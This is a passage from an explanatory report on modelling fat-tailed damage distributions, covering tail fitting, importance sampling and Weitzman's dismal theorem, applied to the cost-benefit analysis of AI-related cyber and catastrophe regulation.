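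A third curve, which Perepolkin and colleagues call the Sech-Myerson distribution, has a fatter tail than either. All three go through the panel's P5, P50 and P95, but they have very different means:

| Family | Tail | P99 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-QPD | Lognormal | $2.6 billion | $266 million |
| Metalog fitted to the logarithm | Power law, index 1.28 | $3.6 billion | $388 million |
| Sech-Myerson | Power law, index 1.10 | $4.3 billion | $678 million |

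The identity-check rule fails with two of these families and passes with the third, so an analyst who uses whichever family the software offers first decides the outcome without noticing.

The difference is even larger for the first panel's percentiles, where the P90 is 13 times the median. The J-QPD gives a mean of about $740 million, but the metalog fitted to the logarithm has a tail index of 0.86, so its mean is infinite. A simulation from that metalog would still produce a finite average, which would depend on the largest value drawn.

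Perepolkin and colleagues suggest that the analyst ask the expert for one more percentile, outside the original three, and switch to a fatter-tailed family if the answer is higher than the curve's value at that percentile. As with the regulator's four distributions, though, P99 differs too little between the families to tell them apart reliably.

*The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* (Hadlock and Bickel, 2019) describes a version of the J-QPD that replaces the normal curve at its core with fatter-tailed ones and adds a tail parameter. The analyst can then change the tail without changing the percentiles used to fit the distribution. This is better than a family with a fixed tail because the analyst can see the tail assumption and vary it.

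The metalog is the more flexible choice when an expert gives more than three percentiles, or three that aren't symmetric around the median. But some sets of percentiles have no valid metalog. The ordinary three-term version, without the logarithm, can't fit the second panel because its curve would fall as p rises near the lower end. The analyst has to check for this whenever the percentiles are very skewed.

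The ordinary metalog works well for quantities with milder tails. *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions* (Khokhlov, 2021) gives an exact formula for the metalog's average beyond any percentile. Suppose the number of attacks a criminal group attempts in a year has a P5 of 75, a median of 200 and a P95 of 500. By this formula, the worst 5% of cases average 612 attempts, only 1.2 times P95, so an input like this doesn't need its own tail branch. For the Pareto tail with an α of 1.1, the same ratio is 11.

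### Joining a separate tail to the fitted curve

The analyst can also use one curve for ordinary years and another for the extremes, usually the generalized Pareto distribution. According to extreme-value theory, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this distribution for nearly all common loss distributions.

For losses above a threshold u, the chance that the excess is greater than y is (1 + ξy/β) to the power −1/ξ. Here ξ is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail, and β sets the scale. The average excess is β/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, as *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) states in a proof. The steps are:

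1. Fit a curve to the percentiles and keep the part below P95.
2. Set the threshold u at P95 and give the tail a probability of 0.05.
3. Choose a tail index, which fixes ξ.
4. Choose β so that the tail passes through one more known point, such as the expert's P99.
5. Calculate the tail average, u + β/(1 − ξ), and combine it with the average below P95.

If β equals ξu, this is the simple Pareto tail used so far. The extra parameter lets the curve match another answer from the expert. If the panel puts P99 at $3 billion and α is 1.1, β is $548 million, the average excess is $6.0 billion, and mean damage is $510 million instead of $709 million. With an α of 1.5 the mean is $313 million, and with 1.05 it is $760 million. The additional answer narrows the range of means, but the mean still depends on α.

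An expert's direct estimate of the average loss above P95 is more useful. If the panel estimates $5 billion, mean damage is $409 million for any α above 1. The value of α then affects only how the tail spreads around its average, which matters for thresholds and for models that apply a nonlinear function to the loss. Norton and colleagues propose a similar way to fit distributions, matching averages beyond chosen percentiles instead of the usual moments. In their test, a curve fitted with extra emphasis on the right tail described skewed data better than curves fitted by two standard methods.

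A joined tail has a clear advantage over a single fitted family because the experts' knowledge of ordinary years can't accidentally determine the size of the disasters. But the analyst has to defend the choice of threshold, scale and tail index. Records of large losses help with all three, but only if enough of them are above the threshold.

### Why more random draws are no cure

Monte Carlo simulation samples from the whole curve, so it has no discretization error. It works very well for a moderate tail. With the first panel's lognormal, a million draws give a mean with a standard error of 0.7%. At a σ of 3 this rises to 9%, which is still small next to the errors of the shortcuts.

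Power laws are much harder. Normally the error of an average halves when the number of draws quadruples. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, explains why this fails when the tail index is below 2. The typical error of a sum of n draws then grows roughly as n to the power 1/α, so the error of the average shrinks as n to the power 1/α − 1. To halve it, the analyst needs 2 to the power α/(α − 1) times as many draws:

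| Tail index | Draws needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as many |

Taleb calculates that getting an equally stable average takes more than a billion times as many observations from a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.14 as from a normal distribution. That index matches the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth.

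The simulated average is usually too low, like the average of past losses. For a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1, the worst one in a million outcomes supply 28% of the mean, and a million draws usually miss most of that. The worst one in a billion still supply 15%, so a billion draws have a similar problem. Running the simulation twice can reveal an error if the two averages are very different, but similar averages prove little, since both runs may have missed the same part of the tail.

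### Sampling the tail on purpose

An analyst can keep the tail by choosing how many draws to take from each part of the distribution. Suppose α is 1.1 and annual damage is capped at $1 trillion, so that the true mean is $458 million. In a plain simulation with 10,000 runs, only about 500 fall above P95, and the standard error is 16% of the mean.

**Stratified sampling** fixes the number of draws in each part of the distribution:

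1. Split the distribution at P95.
2. Take 5,000 draws from below P95 and 5,000 from above it. To draw from above, pick a random number v between 0 and 1 and use $1 billion × v to the power −1/1.1.
3. Run the model on every draw and average the results within each part.
4. Multiply the averages by 0.95 and 0.05 and add them.

The last step weights each part by its real probability, which removes the distortion. The standard error falls to 5%, and plain simulation would need about ten times as many runs to match that.

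**Importance sampling** goes further by drawing from a deliberately fatter tail and correcting each result with a weight. Here the analyst can draw from a Pareto tail with an index of 0.2:

1. Pick a random number v between 0 and 1 and set damage at $1 billion × v to the power −5. Half of these draws are above $32 billion, while under the real tail only 2% of the years above P95 are that bad.
2. Calculate the weight, which is the real probability density at that damage divided by the density used for the draw. With damage r times P95, it is 5.5 × r to the power −0.9.
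3. Run the model on the damage, capped at $1 trillion, and multiply the result by the weight.
4. Average these products over all the tail draws. Multiply by 0.05 and add the part from below P95 as before.

A draw of $32 billion has a weight of 0.24, so it contributes $7.8 billion to the average. A draw of $1 billion contributes $5.5 billion, and one of $1 trillion contributes $11 billion. Because the weighted values are so similar, a few thousand draws give a stable average. With 5,000 tail draws, the standard error of mean damage is 0.7%. Plain simulation would need about 500 times as many runs to match that.

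The analyst can also reuse the same runs for several values of the tail index α, such as 1.05 and 1.5, because only the weights depend on α and need recalculating. This is a strong argument for importance sampling when each run is slow.

The technique fails badly if the analyst samples from a distribution with a thinner tail than the real one. The weights then grow with the size of the loss, and a single rare draw can dominate the result. Xiong (2025) gives related advice in *Discretization approximation*, suggesting that a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy may explore the range of values better.

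Xiong's method replaces random draws with a large set of evenly scattered points. The analyst weights each point by the ratio of the two densities and rescales the weights so that they add to 1. For smooth problems, the error shrinks faster than with random sampling, and two analysts who use the same points get the same answer. The method is still a discretization, but with thousands of values instead of three. Its guarantee for the mean requires a finite mean, so the analyst still needs an upper limit when α is 1 or less.

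Both sampling methods reproduce whatever tail the analyst assumed. A standard error of 0.7% doesn't measure uncertainty about whether α is 1.1 or 1.5, and that choice changes the mean by 50% in this example. Simulation is worth the effort mainly when the model applies a nonlinear function to the loss, or when factors rise together and no formula gives the mean of their product. If damage is only a multiplier in the model, the separate branch gives the same mean with one line of arithmetic.

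### Which method for which model

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs, three percentiles for each | Extended Pearson–Tukey, with high values raised up to six times | Finds where the tail matters but doesn't measure it |
| An input with one peak and a firm limit | Extended Pearson–Tukey | Can overstate the mean if many outcomes sit at the limit |
| A fat tail that the model only multiplies | Separate branch at the tail average | Needs a tail average |
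| A fat tail, with caps or thresholds later in the model | One tail branch per tenfold range, or simulation | More branches to explain |
| A thin-tailed input of known shape in a slow model | Gaussian quadrature | Values make poor scenarios |
| A full curve needed from a few percentiles | J-QPD or metalog, with at least two families compared | The family sets the tail |
| Good records of large losses | Generalized Pareto tail joined to a fitted curve | Sensitive to the tail index |
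| Several factors that rise together, one with a fat tail | Importance sampling | Precise only about the assumed tail |

If the tail index may be 1 or less, each of the methods that models the tail also needs an upper limit.

### What to report

A reader given only an expected damage of $458 million can't tell whether it comes from ordinary years or from one disaster in a thousand years. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which AI developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. The auditors would need four things besides the mean.

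The report should give the share of expected loss that comes from outcomes above the 95th percentile (P95). If that share is 10%, a reader can mostly ignore how the tail was modeled, but if it is 65%, the estimate depends mainly on events that nobody has observed.

**Exceedance probabilities.** Reporting the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion lets readers compare the model with what they know about past events. These probabilities don't show how far damage goes beyond each level, so Norton and colleagues work with a companion measure, the buffered probability of exceedance. Roughly, it is the share of outcomes, counted from the worst down, whose average is a given size. With an α of 1.1 and no upper limit, damage exceeds $100 billion in one year out of 3,200, but the worst 1 in 230 years have average damage of $100 billion.

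The report should state the largest loss the model allows and why a larger loss can't happen. If the limit came from the software, as it can when an analyst fits a bounded curve, the report should state that too.

**The result under several tail indices.** One central estimate hides the assumption that matters most. For the second panel, the report could contain this table, in which the tail share assumes a limit of $1 trillion:

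| Tail above P95 | Chance of more than $10 billion in a year | Tail share above P95 | Mean with a $1 trillion limit | Mean with a $10 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 2,000 | 40% | $266 million | $266 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1 in 630 | 48% | $306 million | $308 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 1 in 250 | 65% | $458 million | $510 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.05 | 1 in 220 | 68% | $501 million | $578 million |

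The rule needs a mean of $600 million, so it fails in every row, even with a limit of $10 trillion. A minister can see from the table that the case for the rule now depends on losses above $10 trillion or on harms the model leaves out.

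## Deciding when the expected value depends on the far tail

A minister who reads the regulator's last table could object that the better methods only replace one problem with another. They include the disasters that the shortcut left out, but their results then depend on disasters nobody has observed.

Climate economists have argued about this since 2009, because much of the expected harm from warming also lies in the tail. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

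### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that when a catastrophe has no known limit, no amount of data can settle how much to spend on avoiding it. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, named this the dismal theorem. The argument compares consumption now with consumption about two centuries from now:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. Weitzman sets its value at C to the power −η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.
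2. Future consumption is uncertain. If its logarithm follows a normal curve and analysts know the standard deviation s, the average value of an extra future dollar is finite. It contains the factor e^(η²s²/2), much like the formula for a lognormal's mean.
3. In practice analysts have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Weitzman assumes that they start with a belief in which the probability of a large s falls only as a power of s.
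4. Some uncertainty about s always remains. Averaging over its possible values turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls as a power of the distance from the centre. More data make the tail steeper, but it stays a power law.
5. Each equal step down in the logarithm of consumption multiplies the value of an extra dollar by the same factor. The probability falls too slowly to make up for this, so the average is infinite.

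A risk-neutral regulator has the same problem with a lognormal damage estimate. With a median of 1 and a σ of 2, the mean is 7.4. If σ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the mean is 33. A one-in-a-million chance that σ is 6 would add 66 to the mean. If the probability of a large σ falls only as a power of σ, these additions keep growing as σ rises, and the mean is infinite.

Weitzman's theorem requires only that risk aversion stays above zero, although summaries often say that it must be strong. Any positive amount is enough because the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption.

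Nobody can pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman adds a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on how much people value survival, measured in multiples of their consumption. If that value is 100, roughly the usual figure for one human life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman proves that the value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value of survival grows, however many observations the analysts have.

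The amount of consumption people would give up to avoid a catastrophe depends heavily on how much they value survival. With η at 2 and survival worth 1,000 times consumption, they would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 100 times consumption, they would give up 33%.

Weitzman applies the theorem only to hazards that could affect everything a society owns at once, because a hazard that threatens a small part of it can cause only a limited loss. The candidates include "runaway computer systems", although climate change seemed the greater worry to Weitzman.

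### Nordhaus's and Pindyck's replies

William Nordhaus, who pioneered climate cost-benefit models, replied with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), which concludes that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the fuller argument and starts with a practical test.

Suppose a building code plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis for the 1,000-year earthquake, the 10,000-year earthquake and so on. Nordhaus calls it weak tail dominance when the distance changes but eventually settles. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy. This is strong tail dominance, the case the dismal theorem describes.

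Nordhaus objects to the theorem's formula for the value of consumption because it makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under that formula, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. A very large but finite loss is more realistic, since people accept small risks of death all the time.

Nordhaus also argues that scientists know more than they can learn from a statistical sample. Ice cores covering 400,000 years suggest that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Nordhaus cites a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that such a limit rules out strong tail dominance.

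The evidence from economic history is less convincing. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was 4.2 for ten-year falls of more than about 15%, and 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. If consumption itself has a power-law tail, the average value of an extra dollar is infinite when risk aversion is at least as large as the tail index. Nordhaus puts the threshold one higher, which is correct for average utility but not for the average value of an extra dollar, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem. Weitzman's risk aversion of 2 is well below 4.2 but within one standard error of 2.4. The countries also never all collapsed at once, so the record can't show how bad a global collapse would be.

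Nordhaus's most useful point for a regulator is that the theorem does not include a policy. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their size should not affect how much we spend on stopping smaller ones. The identity-check rule may have the same limitation. Suppose it halves the damage in years below $10 billion but does nothing in worse years, because those are caused only by attackers who can steal a model and so avoid the check. Its benefit is then between $129 million and $137 million a year under all four tails. That is less than the rule's $300 million cost, so the rule fails the cost-benefit test and the regulator no longer needs to know α.

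Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* limits the value of an extra dollar and finds that the infinite result disappears. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. For example, a 10% chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $1 billion. If society counts any loss above $100 billion as $100 billion, the expected loss from the rarer disaster falls to $100 million, while the other stays at $1 billion.

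Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that nobody would really pay everything to avoid a fat tail, but objects that every way of making the result finite leaves a large number that depends on the method used. Weitzman asks economists to publish results under many different assumptions about extremes and to admit when the answers disagree. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when benefit-cost analysis applies, which is close to Weitzman's position.

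### How much the upper limit matters

The two economists agree that a limit makes the expected value finite. Whether the answer still depends heavily on that limit is something a modeller can calculate. This table uses the second panel's estimate, in which P95 is $1 billion, and counts any loss above the limit as equal to it:

| Largest loss in a year | Mean if α = 1.5 | Mean if α = 1.1 | Mean if α = 0.8 |
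|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (100 times P95) | $299 million | $394 million | $587 million |
| $1 trillion (1,000 times P95) | $306 million | $458 million | $954 million |
| $100 trillion (100,000 times P95) | $309 million | $551 million | $2.46 billion |
| No limit | $309 million | $709 million | Infinite |

With an α of 1.5, the limit hardly matters. With an α of 1.1, raising it from $1 trillion to $100 trillion adds 20% to the mean, which is weak tail dominance. With an α of 0.8, the same change multiplies the mean by 2.6, and the mean grows without bound as the limit rises. Weitzman's warning therefore applies fully when α is 1 or less, and only mildly above that.

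For one year's cyber damage alone, $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, is a generous limit. If the model also counts deaths, the limit depends on whose lives the analyst includes and how the analyst values them:

- Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for human extinction. With an α of 1.1, this limit gives a mean of $577 million.
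- Counting 330 million American lives at $7 million each gives a limit of $2.3 quadrillion and a mean of $593 million.
- Counting 8 billion lives at the same price gives $56 quadrillion and a mean of $625 million.

The rule passes only if the mean is at least $600 million, which requires counting foreign lives. But its net benefit is within about $13 million of zero in all three cases, so choosing the wrong limit would cost little.

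Some philosophers would also count everyone who would have lived if humanity had not gone extinct, which raises the limit enormously. Shulman and Thornley reject this as a basis for government policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. About 80% of the American life-years their package would save belong to people already alive, and those life-years alone are worth about $517 billion, more than the package costs.

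Extending a cyber-damage curve to extinction is also doubtful. With an α of 1.1, the chance of $56 quadrillion in damage in one year is about 1 in 7 billion. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction over 100 years works out to about 1 in 2,000 a year. An analyst who wants to include extinction should give it a separate branch with its own probability, because the curve gives no information about it.

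### Four ways to decide

The simplest rule is to use the expected value with a stated limit on losses. This works well when every limit the analyst can defend leads to the same decision, as all cyber limits up to $100 trillion do when α is 1.1. It works badly when α may be below 1, because the decision can then change, with a mean of $587 million failing and one of $954 million passing.

A regulator can avoid estimating the mean by using a legal limit on exceedance probability. Suppose the law allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of more than $10 billion in damage. Without the identity checks, the chance is 1 in 630 if α is 1.5 and 1 in 250 if α is 1.1. By halving all damage, the checks lower these chances to about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 540, so they bring the risk within the limit only if α is 1.5. The regulator needs to know the tail only up to $20 billion, which is much easier than knowing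 it up to $100 trillion. But, like California's billion-dollar definition of catastrophic risk, such a law treats all damage above the line the same, and the regulator can't use it to tell whether the checks are worth $300 million.

Break-even analysis looks for a switching value, such as the probability at which a measure starts to be worth its cost. Suppose the regulator trusts the lognormal, with its mean of $266 million, and worries separately about a $1 trillion attack. For the measure to break even, that attack would have to add $334 million to the mean, which requires a yearly probability of about 1 in 3,000. The experts then only have to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower than that.

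By the same method, Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in only 1 world in 1,600, fewer than the 1 in 1,000 they estimate. AI safety research and governance would account for up to $10 billion of the cost, and that part breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in 1 world in 65,000.

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody knows their probability. Under its strictest form, a regulator chooses the option with the least bad worst case. That regulator would reject Phillips-Robins's example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions. The rule gives no guidance for a pandemic, because every available policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome. The identity checks have the same problem, since a determined attacker might get past them.

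A softer version applies precaution only above some level of plausibility, but the regulator then needs a probability to set that level. Precaution can also justify either restricting AI or developing it, because AI might cause a disaster or help prevent one. Weitzman describes the dismal theorem as a kind of precautionary principle but wants regulators to judge its relevance case by case.

### Whether to put numbers on an AI catastrophe

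Break-even analysis still requires someone to judge whether a probability is plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can do this for human extinction from AI. Car insurers estimate risk from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and data on thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

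This leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

Track records can't show whose risk estimates are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, detecting this fault would take around 100 million forecasts. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.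 They oppose restricting AI development based on these forecasts.

Phillips-Robins answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that policymakers can't avoid probabilities. A government that decides not to act is betting that the risk is too small to justify the cost, just as someone who crosses a road is betting that they won't be hit. Stating the probability at least lets others criticise it. But Phillips-Robins also wants every such calculation to come with a plausible argument in words. A sensible analyst gives very uncertain estimates less weight, and a claim that one policy will save billions of lives may be a sign of a mistake.

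The two sides disagree less about cheap measures than about expensive ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk by 2100 is about 0.05 percentage points per decade. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself by removing about 3% of that risk. If the true risk were 100 times smaller, even removing all of it would not justify the cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the superforecasters' estimate may be far too high. For a measure as costly as halting AI development, the case depends on which forecast is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much harder to answer. Their objection is weaker for cyber damage, which has a record of smaller losses.

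Carpenter and colleagues agree that the usual methods fail when nobody has described the events, so their underwriters would work from written scenarios. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system closes. Writing out the steps can also reduce fear, because some catastrophes look less likely when described in detail.

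Their mathematical model cannot handle fat tails as it stands, because it assumes that the losses have a finite moment-generating function, a formula that yields all their moments. Weitzman defines a fat tail as one for which this function is infinite, so the model excludes every fat-tailed distribution, even the lognormal. Giving each scenario a maximum loss would solve this, because any distribution with a maximum has a finite one.

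### Which disagreements a better discretization can settle

Suppose two officials accept the second panel's percentiles and agree on an α of 1.1 and a limit of $1 trillion, but one uses extended Pearson–Tukey and the other gives the tail its own branch. They disagree only about arithmetic, and they can settle it by using the separate branch.

If one official thinks α is 1.5 and the other thinks it is 1.1, both can calculate correctly and get $306 million and $458 million, respectively. If the identity checks cost $300 million, both officials reject the rule and don't need to agree on α. If the checks cost $200 million, the officials would need better evidence about the tail, and no choice of branches can replace that evidence.

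Arithmetic can't settle whether American regulators should count foreign deaths, or whether a government may restrict a technology because of a probability that many reasonable people reject. But an official who refuses to put a number on extinction can still support a measure whose other benefits exceed its cost. Shulman and Thornley make this case for the pandemic measures they propose, which cost less than $32 billion a year. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. The measures would be worth their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%.
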